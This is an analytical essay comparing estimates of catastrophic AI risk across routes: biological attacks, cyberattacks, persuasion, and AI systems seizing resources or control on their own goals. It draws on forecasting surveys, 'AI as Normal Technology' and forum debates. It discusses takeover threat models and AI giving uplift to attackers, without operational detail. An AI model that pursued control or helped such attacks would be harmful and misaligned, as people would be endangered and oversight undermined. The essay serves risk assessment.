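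He thought deep learning, the method behind language models, might have fundamental limits, and he cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. These doubts about future models had little to do with routes. An analyst who shared his view of takeover but expected faster progress would have reached a higher estimate.

The two probabilities also aren't independent. Baum considers the possibility that language models only recognise patterns in text without understanding the outside world. Such a model might never think of seizing resources, but it probably couldn't seize them either. If a model understands the world, both *P*ₜ and *P*ₖ may rise. Evidence of greater capability can therefore be evidence about goals, and no formula can fully separate the two.

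### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. Here they mainly address the idea that a highly capable AI would take control for itself. They don't identify the route that requires the least capability, because they think intelligence alone gives an AI little power on any route.

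*AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. On this view, an AI becomes powerful only if it gets tools and access, and people can limit both. They can audit and monitor a system, install fail-safes and give it no more access than its task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect powerful technologies to spread slowly, and they divide the process into three steps. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

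This argument widens the gap more on some routes than on others, so it doesn't justify a large cut to the estimate of total risk. It is strongest for dependence and automated industry, which require companies and governments to adopt AI and hand it control, and weakest for cyberattacks by people, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out.

How much reliability matters also depends on the route. In a slide presentation, Narayanan points to a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably, and notes that passing the bar exam is different from doing a lawyer's job. A model too unreliable to run a power station can still help a hacker, who can easily try again after a failure, but it would help much less in a hidden laboratory.

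If cyberattack is the route that requires the least capability, the distinction between capability and power reduces total risk much less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor separately propose to address misuse by making society more resilient instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. This approach works mainly at the persistence stage, and its success depends on how quickly people repair old systems and prepare hospitals.

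Part of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how capable AI will become and when. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they say their account of how people and AI will divide work does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Someone who expects such systems could accept their account of present AI and still expect a catastrophe.

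### Forecasts for a single route

Surveys that ask the same people to forecast under different conditions provide the best test of how much one route matters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered only the biological route but put no limit on who caused the epidemic.

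| Condition | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed models whose restrictions are hard to get around, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By making the route harder, they together removed about nine-tenths of the increase that AI had added to the forecast. Neither safeguard is fully in place.

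These forecasts are too rough to support fine comparisons. The median forecast was slightly higher if AI did well on a virology test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, although the second is surely more dangerous.

Intent also limits how much AI raises the risk. The experts put the annual risk at only 1.25% even if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, which would mean AI had removed most of the difficulty of one major step. They presumably thought that few people would try, or that most attempts would fail at a later step.

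*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on the website of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. If AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of the operational steps also found a significant effect, the chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Much of the increase in risk could therefore come from smaller changes in capability, before AI reaches the threshold.

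Most experts in the 2025 survey also misjudged the timing. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months. Taken literally, their forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 other forecasters around the time of Active Site's laboratory trial, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the outcome now also included $1 trillion in damage. Because the two groups were different, this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it does suggest that people react more strongly to a capability when they imagine it than when it arrives.

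In the second survey, 65 people answered again after learning that AI had not detectably helped novices in the laboratory, which made the route look harder than expected. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but rose to 1.3% when they imagined a future trial in which half of the participants succeeded.

In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, fairly close to everyone else's, and disagreed among themselves nearly as much, so different views about laboratory work probably explain only a small part of the disagreement.

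The rest could come from different views about how many people would attempt an attack, how well a pathogen would spread or how often laboratories have accidents, since the question counted accidental releases. Some of it may be noise, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.005% and 0.05%. The survey does not separate these explanations. Answers became much more similar in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's predictions.

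### The survey of 272 experts

The biology surveys can show how much a route's difficulty matters, but not which route requires the least capability. The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers many more dangers. Experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. They answered in three rounds and saw the other experts' anonymous results and reasons between rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

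| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under present practices | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

False information here means errors that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation and influence is closer to the persuasion route. It was not among the five most severe risks, and its chance of catastrophe with precautions was also between 5% and 10%. Still, 22.1% of the experts named it as one of their three greatest concerns, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. Many experts may worry about manipulation for reasons other than sudden catastrophe.

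The categories don't correspond to routes. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion, weapons development and hacking. It differs from "weapons and cyberattacks" mainly by also covering accidents and AI systems with the wrong goals, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they are probably correlated. Assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

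The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks looks far higher than the biology forecasts, since a risk of 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years. The definition of catastrophe probably explains part of the difference, because $100 billion in losses is enough to qualify, and a cyberattack might cause that without killing many people. If so, the survey's figure depends mainly on the cyber route, and it would fall much more if cyberattacks became harder to carry out than if pandemics became harder to cause. This can't be checked because the survey gives one figure for weapons and cyberattacks together.

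This survey also reports means, whereas the biology surveys report medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Baum suggests that on some questions about future AI there may be no real experts to ask.

Two people who agree about every route could still give estimates a hundred times apart if they define catastrophe differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030.

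### Can biology be half of the risk?

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right*, shows how hard it is to divide a total among routes. It discusses the Ragnarök series, a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about what might cause a global catastrophe. The forecasts for the separate causes added up to 132%. This may be because different people answered different questions, and some disasters may also belong to two categories. The forecast for biology was 27%, and the post's author guessed that AI would also be a cause in about half of those cases.

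One commenter, who did not expect an intelligence explosion, thought the overlap between AI risk and biological risk was close to 100% in the near and medium term because other means of extinction were too difficult. On that view, the biological route requires far less capability than any other, and blocking it would remove nearly all of the near-term extinction risk from AI.

Another commenter, who works on biological risk, disagreed. They doubted that anyone could design a disease that kills everyone while people try to stop it, and thought biology was nowhere near half of the total. A determined attacker might combine a pathogen with disinformation and attacks on fragile systems, so solving the biological problem would leave other dangers. The two commenters disagree about which route requires the least capability, but they also have somewhat different outcomes in mind, because the second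 thought biology could still cause a catastrophe short of extinction.

People who agree on the risk from each route can still assign biology different shares of the total. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 3 percentage points from people using pathogens with AI help, 3 from AI systems using pathogens on their own, and 4 from AI systems using other means. Biology's share is 60% if we sort disasters by weapon, but 30% if we count everything AI systems do on their own separately. Closing the biological route could remove up to 6 points, though less if some attackers switched to another method.

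*Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, 2025) raises the same problem. Cotra put existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. When a reader asked, she guessed that the biology figure included people misusing AI, and said she had largely taken her numbers from someone else. She did not say how many of the AI disasters would involve a pathogen. Closing the biological route would remove much of the 20 to 30% if an AI seeking control would usually rely on a pathogen, but very little if it had several equally good methods.

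Her figure for AI may be higher because she thinks AI systems would have many routes to choose from, that they are likely to have dangerous goals, or both. We can't tell which from the two numbers. In a better survey, the same people would give their total estimate, then their estimate if one route were closed, and then their estimate if AI systems never acted on goals of their own.
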